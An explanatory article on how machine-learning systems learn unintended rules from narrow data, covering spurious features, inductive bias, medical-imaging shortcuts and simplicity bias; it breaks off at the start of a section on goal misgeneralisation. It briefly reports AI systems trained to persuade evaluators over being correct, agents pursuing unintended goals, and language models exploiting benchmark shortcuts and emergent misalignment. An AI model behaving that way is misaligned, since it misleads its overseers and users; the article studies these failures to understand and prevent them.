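# How AI systems learn the wrong lesson from narrow training data

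## How a learner can fit every example and still learn the wrong rule

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. This is useful when nobody can write the instructions. For example, no one has a complete list of the pixel patterns that can depict a cat. But more than one rule always fits a finite set of examples, so a program can match every example and still learn a rule its designers didn't intend. Researchers have documented this in image classifiers, game-playing agents and, more recently, language models, where training on one narrow kind of bad example can lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

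### What training consists of

A training example pairs an input with the right answer, such as an email with the label "urgent". Training on such examples produces a model, a program that turns inputs into answers. A model whose answers are categories is also called a classifier. Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these networks pass data through layers of simple connected units, and that the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. The designers' intentions shape this process only through the examples and the method of scoring answers.

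Engineers keep part of the data out of training and test the finished model on it. A model that has only memorised its examples does badly on this test.

Some tasks have no list of right answers. In reinforcement learning, the system is rewarded for good outcomes or penalised for bad ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Language models are trained in several stages, including pretraining on an enormous body of text, which gives them broad knowledge, and then fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset, which adapts them to a purpose or a style of answering.

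### The mail sorter

Suppose a company trains software to move urgent mail to the top of the inbox, using 1,000 old messages. By chance, managers wrote all 200 of the urgent messages and other staff wrote the remaining 800. The company wants the software to learn the rule "the content is urgent", but the rule "the sender is a manager" also sorts every message correctly. If the company held back a fifth of the messages for testing, both rules would still score 100%, because the test messages follow the same pattern.

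Then the sorter goes into use, and the next 1,000 messages look like this:

| Kind of message | In training | In use | Sender rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, from a manager | 200 | 100 | right |
| Urgent, from other staff | 0 | 100 | wrong |
| Not urgent, from a manager | 0 | 100 | wrong |
| Not urgent, from other staff | 800 | 700 | right |

The sender rule is right on 800 messages, or 80%, but a sorter that marked nothing urgent would score the same. The rule misses half the urgent mail, and half of what it moves to the top isn't urgent. It is wrong on every message in the two middle rows and right on all the others.

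The sender's rank is a spurious feature because it correlates with the right answer in the archive but not reliably elsewhere. A message from either middle row would have been a counterexample, meaning a training example on which the two rules give different answers, but the archive contains no such messages.

Four rules built from these two features match the archive perfectly, because training left two rows of the table empty and a rule can give either answer for each. The other two rules are "urgent content and a manager" and "urgent content or a manager". Each would be right on 900 of the new messages. The stricter one would miss 100 emergencies, and the looser one would flag 100 trivial notes. Real messages have far more than two features, and every combination that never occurs in training doubles the number of rules that fit.

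Why did the held-out test give no warning? Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definitions. For a classifier *h* and a sample *S* of labelled examples, the empirical error is the share of the sample that *h* gets wrong:

L_S(h) = (number of examples in S with h(x) ≠ y) / (number of examples in S).

The true risk, L_D(h), is the probability that *h* gets a fresh case from the distribution *D* wrong. The classical theorems of learning theory give conditions under which error on the training examples is a good guide to true risk, and they assume that the training examples and the fresh cases both come from *D*. A held-out test relies on the same assumption. If *D* contains only mail like the archive's, in which only managers write urgent mail, then the sender rule's true risk is zero and the test measured it correctly. The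 rule starts to make errors out of distribution, on kinds of mail that the archive did not cover.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits these photographs is to identify the animal correctly, whatever the pixel's colour. Another gives the same answers when the pixel is red but the opposite answers when it is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the classical theorems do not rule it out, so something else must explain why networks avoid it.

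They also prove a condition under which a rule does carry over to new data. The result applies to rules that depend on at most *k* of *n* features. Given enough examples, every such rule that fits the training data will also do well on new data, provided that the new data has the same distribution over the features that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. All other features may change freely. The number of examples needed grows only with *k* log *n*, plus a term for how flexible the rules are. The mail sorter shows why the condition has to cover both rules. The share of urgent messages is 20% both in the archive and in use, so the feature that the intended rule depends on has not shifted. Its relation to the sender's rank has shifted, and only the learned rule uses the sender's rank.

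### Why every learner needs a bias

All four rules fit the data equally well, so the learner must choose between them on some other basis. Mitchell called such a basis a bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The usual term today is inductive bias.

Inductive bias takes two forms. A restriction bias makes some rules impossible to learn. For example, a sorter that receives only the body of each message, with the sender's name removed, cannot learn the sender rule. A preference bias ranks the rules that remain. In a neural network, much of this ranking is implicit in the architecture and the training algorithm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that which of two equally good fits a network reaches can also depend on its random starting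 weights.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learner can do well on average by following the data without any bias. The mail table is large enough to show why. Two kinds of message are missing from the archive, so there are four possible combinations of correct labels for them. Whatever rule a learner picks, it gets both kinds right under one combination, one kind right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average score is 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make the same count for bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. There are eight kinds of bowl, and after a learner has tasted six, the remaining two again allow four combinations, so no method of guessing beats another on average. The general result covers every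 yes-or-no classification problem of this sort.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a good case that this goes too far. The average treats every possible world as equally likely, and in a world drawn that way, the cases already seen carry no information about the rest. Assuming that all worlds are equally likely therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It is still true that no method that works from data alone succeeds everywhere, and that every such method has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as an explicit input alongside the data, which makes the bias visible and lets one judge the method relative to it.

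Real datasets are far simpler than random ones, so the world we live in is evidently not an average over all possible worlds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure this simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Neural networks also favour simplicity. Even untrained language models with random weights prefer simple sequences of numbers to complex ones. This match helps to explain why machine learning succeeds as often as it does. But neural networks are still not universal learners, because their biases are restrictive assumptions like any other method's, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual fitted model to good performance on new cases. Classical theory has such theorems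 only for the simplicity of the whole class of models from which the learner chooses.

A bias toward simple rules could make the mail sorter more likely to learn the wrong one, because looking up a sender in a list of managers takes a much shorter program than judging whether a message is urgent.

Which rule counts as simple also depends on the terms used to describe the world. Aaronson and colleagues trace this point to a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that green would not seem the simpler idea to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, green from then on) as their basic colour words. They would have to define green in a contrived way, as grue until the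 date and bleen afterwards. A network has no vocabulary in the ordinary sense, but its weights can express some rules more easily than others, which similarly affects which rules are simple for it.

The word "bias" has two other common meanings. To a statistician, bias is systematic error, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. A model too simple for the pattern in its data has this kind of bias, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how it shrinks as models grow more complex. Inductive bias does not go away as models grow, because a network large enough to fit every example exactly still ends up with one of the many rules that do so. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice against a group of people. An inductive bias is not in itself an error or an injustice, but it can lead to both. For example, a sorter that has learned the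 sender rule will put every emergency reported by a junior employee at the bottom of the pile.

### Incompetence, wrong rewards and wrong rules

When a trained system misbehaves in use, learning the wrong rule is only one possible cause. Suppose the company opens an office abroad and receives mail in a language missing from the archive. The sorter can't handle this mail and marks it more or less at random. It needs broader training or a more capable model.

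Suppose instead that whoever labelled the archive marked everything from a manager as urgent, even lunch invitations, out of caution or deference. The labels themselves would be wrong, and a sorter that learned them perfectly would still sort badly. This is called reward misspecification, a term that covers faulty labels as well as faulty rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which human evaluators unintentionally rewarded persuasiveness. Their feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

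In the original example, every label was right and the sorter worked smoothly, but it still learned the wrong rule. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation when a system that pursues goals keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

Shah and colleagues show one agent failing in two of these ways. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it can learn by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was simple incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided every obstacle but followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. It usually did worse than an agent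 that stood still or moved at random would have.

An agent can fail because it is incompetent or because it has the wrong goal, and fixing the first problem can make the second worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of what its actions will lead to. Improving that model fixes incompetence, but if the agent's goal is wrong, it also makes the agent better at reaching that goal.

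The boundary between a wrong objective and a wrong generalisation is not always sharp. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the two can occur together, and that wrong objectives often result from specifying objectives too loosely. By that standard, the archive itself could be called a poor specification, since nothing in it separates urgency from rank. That depends on whether the specification includes the choice of examples or only the scoring of each one. The narrower reading, which counts only the scoring, is more useful for repairing the sorter. Rechecking the labels would not help, because none are wrong; the company has to find messages of the two missing kinds. Better supervision has the same limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that overseers can give feedback only on actions that come up within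 the training distribution, however good their judgement is.

### The tank that was really the weather

People have taught this lesson for decades with a story about tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told in 2008, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified all of these correctly, along with another 100 photographs that the researchers had kept back. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

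This story is a military version of the mail sorter, including the perfect held-out test, but it probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. In some versions the photographs with tanks are the sunny ones, and in others the photographs of empty woods are. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed the way two rolls of film had been developed. In some versions the network fails on its first held-out photographs, which would point to a different fault, overfitting, where a model memorises its examples.

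None of these versions traces back to a report by anyone who was there. The earliest printed account that the essay quotes at length is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the episode a "legend". Jeff Kaufman notes in *Detecting Tanks* that they don't try to give a source. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, retold the story in a book that year without the word "legend".

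In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group's surviving papers mention no such failure, and one of them describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. The most likely source of the story is a remark that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin made at a meeting in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email, Fredkin remembered hearing a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He recalled standing up afterwards to object that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone ever checked. The essay suggests that the talk concerned Kanal's project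 and that retelling turned Fredkin's objection into a discovery. That link is conjecture, and classified reports could still contradict this account, but the surviving evidence favours an audience remark over a real failure as the story's origin.

A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, does have a source. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained that classifier badly in 2016 to see whether people would notice the flaw when shown an explanation of its decisions.

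The essay goes on to argue that the danger is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. Image networks now typically start from pretraining on large and varied collections, and engineers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures, so a network would have trouble relying on brightness alone. This is a fair point about brightness, but it does not help with a feature that nobody thought to vary, such as the sender's rank. Measured cases also tend to be less dramatic than the legend. In 2011, Torralba and Efros took a classifier that had learned "car" from one standard image collection and tested it on the cars in another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, which is a large drop but still shows that it had learned something about cars.

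## Finding the rival rules in a dataset and predicting which one the learner takes

The gaps in a dataset that allow a rival rule are often visible before training, and finding them mostly takes counting. When several rules fit the data, predicting which one a network will learn is harder, because it depends on what is easy for that particular network to learn.

### The cross-tabulation audit

An audit starts with a list of every input feature available to the learner, including those the designers consider irrelevant, because only the labels separate relevant features from irrelevant ones during training. For the mail sorter, the list includes the words of the message, its length, the signature, the time of sending and the sender's rank.

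The auditor next cross-tabulates each feature with the label, counting the examples in each combination of the two. An empty cell marks a kind of case that the data give no information about. The auditor can then write down the rule that the gap leaves open, such as "urgent if the sender is a manager", and estimate how often such cases will occur in use.

| Sender and label | Whole archive | Random fifth held out for testing |
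|---|---|---|
| Manager, urgent | 200 | about 40 |
| Manager, not urgent | 0 | 0 |
| Other staff, urgent | 0 | 0 |
| Other staff, not urgent | 800 | about 160 |

A random split holds out about a fifth of the messages in each cell, so the two empty cells are also empty in the held-out set, and redrawing the split doesn't change that. Statisticians use "positivity" for the condition that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of trained models to a lack of positivity.

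Nearly empty cells are almost as dangerous as empty ones. Suppose five of the 200 urgent messages had come from other staff. The held-out fifth would contain one of them on average, so the sender rule would still score about 99.5%, high enough that few engineers would investigate.

The audit can't cover every combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label make 2^11 = 2,048 combinations, so an archive of 1,000 messages has no examples of more than half of them. A practical audit checks single features first, then the pairs most likely to stop occurring together when the system is in use.

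Images pose another difficulty because features such as the background or the camera used aren't already listed in a table. As medical researchers have done, auditors can tabulate what they know about each image's origin, then train a separate network to test whether it can predict that origin from the pixels.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their counts give this cross-tabulation:

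| Source | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 39 | 3,768 | 1.0% |

Both hospitals have X-rays with and without pneumonia, but the hospital is still a strong clue. The study scored its models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A rule that ignores the lungs could rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. In 73% of such pairs drawn from the two hospitals, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule is right. In 2% the sources are reversed and the rule is wrong. In the other 25% both images come from the same hospital, and the rule does no better than chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86, and the researchers measured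 0.861 on their test images.

A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The internal results already contained a warning sign, since the network scored much lower on images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or NIH alone (0.733), where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how many of the pneumonia cases came from each. As the hospital became a stronger clue to pneumonia, the network scored higher on those two hospitals and lower in Indiana. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, it scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

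A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. Another network separated images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without error. The department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand, which shows that an auditor's list can easily miss a feature.

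The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also showed no significant drop on the Indiana set. The artificial training sets are therefore better evidence than the headline gap between 0.931 and 0.815.

### COVID-19 detectors and marks on the film

Early in the pandemic, several research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, which left the same two cells empty as in the mail archive. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Networks trained on it lost half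 their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted the left-or-right markers and the edges of the image. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four of these raised the negative image's score as much, and none lowered the positive image's score as much.

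The detectors did rely partly on the lungs. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lung fields, as real disease does, but it also changed the markers and borders. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

Collecting both kinds of image from one region of Spain did not close the gap, because the positive and negative images still came from different hospitals and periods. Testing a network at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, if more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that detects the patient's sex will appear to detect the disease at both.

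Later work supports the diagnosis and has automated parts of the audit. *AutoQC*, a free set of tools from *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checks X-ray collections before training. The same paper cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one known shortcut. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones, the shortcut is present. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes may still contain shortcuts for which no one has built a detector.

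A model's performance can also fall on new data from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. Such a drop has several possible causes, so it is a reason to audit the model but doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

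### Equal test scores, different rules

In the pneumonia data, a network that used the hospital as a cue scored better on familiar hospitals than one that ignored it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the training data reward the wrong rule. The mail sorter has a different problem, which they call underspecification. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

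Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. More early case counts would not distinguish the two, so epidemiologists use outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

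To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

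Pretraining made the models better on average but did not make them all learn the same rule. A larger classifier, pretrained on about 300 million images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs. Its copies differed less than those of ResNet-50 on these photographs, but more on photographs with altered contrast.

The language model BERT showed the effect as well. The team pretrained it five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but the correlation between their associations of gender with occupation and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

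More recent models still diverge in this way. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested models that match images to written descriptions. One test, UrbanCars, shows city or country cars against city or country backgrounds, next to a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever of these eight combinations it handles worst. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet but had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, so models with similar ordinary scores can differ widely on their weakest cases. The two models also differed in design and training data, so the gap has more possible causes than the one between D'Amour's copies.

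An engineer can run a simpler version of this check by training several copies of the model with different random seeds and looking for inputs on which they disagree. Disagreement shows that the data don't settle which rule to learn, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because all the copies may share a bias toward the same wrong rule.

### When two rules fit equally, the prior decides

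Bayes' rule gives a compact account of which rule should win:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(rule) × P(data | rule)

The left side is the posterior, the weight a rule deserves after one has seen the data. The prior, P(rule), is its weight beforehand. The likelihood, P(data | rule), measures how well the rule predicts the data. To compare a rival rule R with the intended rule I, divide one posterior by the other:

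P(R | data) / P(I | data) = [P(R) / P(I)] × [P(data | R) / P(data | I)]

If both rules fit every example equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds depend only on the prior. A learner that starts out favouring the sender rule over the content rule by four to one will still favour it by four to one after 1,000 messages like those in the archive, or after a million.

A single counterexample would change this. If we assume a 1% chance that a message is mislabelled under either rule, an urgent message from a junior employee is 99 times as probable under the content rule, and the odds become about 25 to one in favour of that rule.

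Neural networks do not carry out this calculation. The "prior" here stands for the network's inductive bias, and the formula is useful only if someone can measure that bias.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do so by rewriting the formula in terms of description length. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of two costs, both in bits:

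total cost = L + N × d

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and corresponds to the prior. N is the number of training examples. d is the average number of extra bits per example needed to record the right labels, given the rule's predictions, so it is larger for rules that predict badly. The learner takes the rule with the fewest total bits.

A simple rival rule therefore wins on small datasets, and the intended rule overtakes it, if it predicts better, once

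N > (L_intended − L_rival) / (d_rival − d_intended).

For example, if the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 10,000 examples. In the mail archive, both rules predict equally well, so the intended rule saves no bits and the learner never switches.

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort by whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits were also coloured, and the colours correlated with the label. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. In a second version, small watermarks also helped to predict the label, but only for a network that had memorised many separate patterns. Networks in this version relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones. More data can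 therefore lead a network away from the intended rule as well as toward it. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The fit is impressive, but the setting was artificial and the features were easy to separate. Features in real data overlap, and even in this experiment the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next instead of switching abruptly. Marty and colleagues also estimated L by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the errors each network made before it had learned its feature. In their account, a "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples.

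### How strong the preference for simple rules can be

The tendency of neural networks to favour simple rules, called simplicity bias, can make them ignore most of the useful information in their input.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), the researchers joined pairs of pictures. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard networks trained on the combined images classified them all correctly using only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs hardly changed the networks' outputs, but randomly replacing the digits reduced their performance to chance.

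The digits in that experiment were also slightly more reliable than the photographs, so simplicity was not their only advantage. A second experiment removed this ambiguity by making the simplest feature the least reliable. It used lists of numbers and measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. The simplest feature needed one piece but could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the others needed six and could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. In another test, where every feature was fully predictive, the networks used one simple feature instead of 249 complex ones.

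The networks still ignored the complex features after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. Combining several networks did not fix this either.

These results show that an extreme preference is possible, but not how common it is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give such a definition for networks with a single hidden layer. It is less obvious which features are simple in photographs, where nobody can count the pieces of a boundary.

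### Shape, texture and what counts as simple

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They made images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and counted how often the answers matched each one. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

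The same study gives a reason to doubt that networks of this kind inherently find texture simpler. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same architecture on them from scratch. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the one trained on ordinary ImageNet. Texture was a good enough rule for ordinary ImageNet. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

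In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They argue that the conflicting images favoured texture, because the borrowed texture also filled the background and carried colours and fragments of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

The researchers instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut images into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the same network kept only 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods and 76% for people.

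The two studies measure different things. A network can follow texture when the cues conflict but not need it when they agree. Images with conflicting cues are the more direct test for predicting which rival rule a network will adopt, but the objections to these particular images are serious enough to put the 77.9% figure in doubt. Both studies show that changing the training can substantially change which cues the same architecture relies on. Burgert and colleagues also found that medical models rely more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

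The design of the network also affects which rule it learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the bias towards simple rules comes from a common component called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They searched for replacements suited to particular tasks. For image classification, the best replacements were almost identical to the standard components. For tables of data, predicting quantities and some shortcut problems, replacements that favoured more complex rules did better.

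*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that the size of the weight adjustments in training changes which features networks learn, and that larger adjustments make them less dependent on spurious ones.

Earlier training can also change which rules are simple for a network. A network that has already learned to recognise birds needs few new examples to learn a rule about birds, even if that rule would take a long description from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the intended rule simpler in this way, though their experiments used networks with random starting weights. Pretraining can make rival rules simpler too.

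"Networks prefer simple rules" is therefore a useful prediction only once someone has specified the network and its history. To measure whether sender or content is simpler for a particular mail sorter, a designer can make two copies of the archive, one with the message text scrambled and the other with the senders scrambled. The designer then trains the sorter on growing portions of each copy and compares how many messages it needs to learn each rule. If it needs 50 messages for the sender rule and 5,000 for the content rule, it will probably learn the sender rule from the original archive.

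### Larger pretrained models still use spurious features

The studies from 2025 and 2026 give only partial support to the idea that larger models trained on more data avoid these problems, and most of that support concerns data, not model size. Such models might be expected to outgrow the problems because they can represent more complex rules and have seen more of the world.

Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 vision-language models, using a rank correlation between model size and accuracy that is 1 if larger models always do better and 0 if size makes no difference. The correlation was 0.68 for ImageNet accuracy. For worst-group accuracy, it was 0.48 on a test with one spurious feature, where gender goes along with hair colour, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two. The correlation was 0.52 on UrbanCars images where background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 where both conflicted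 with it. This pattern suggests that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, so the researchers looked at 26 cases in which only size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 cases and fell in 13, so size did not reliably predict whether accuracy would improve or decline.

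The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Careful data selection also seemed to help. Models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, though some of this gap may come from other differences between the models. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards, and none of the models were trained further on the test tasks.

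*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested more capable systems. It collected 124 spurious patterns from questions about real images and tried them on 15 large vision-language models. Even the best models of the time often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

The cleanest comparison of language models of different sizes comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). It examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example answers. The answers contained accidental patterns. For instance, those in Malay and Indonesian tended to be short, and all three models learned to be brief in those languages. The smallest model picked up such patterns most consistently, but the study found no clear trend with size.

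Changing the fine-tuning method does not reliably prevent the problem either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on data in which a spurious pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task.

A high benchmark score can depend on spurious features. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) studied tests in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often keep much of their accuracy on these tests when all the nouns are deleted, even though many of the questions should then be unanswerable. One explanation is that the models have memorised the test. To check this, the researchers wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen. With the nouns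 deleted, all eight language models tested kept more of their accuracy on items written in the style of a standard benchmark than on items without its telltale cues. This suggests that the models rely on shortcuts in the benchmark rather than memorisation.

In that study, only a model that reasons before answering departed from the general pattern, but longer reasoning does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, without worked examples. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini reasoned for longer, their predictions got worse, and the paper describes their attention shifting from study hours to weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. These are all 2025 models, and because their results differed,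 it is unclear how newer reasoning models would behave on the same task.

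## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that has learned a rival rule gives wrong answers one at a time, but an agent that has learned a rival goal can take a whole series of actions towards an outcome nobody wanted. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward misspecification, in which the agent exploits a faulty reward and scores highly on it. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the training reward, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

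### Two goals, one behaviour

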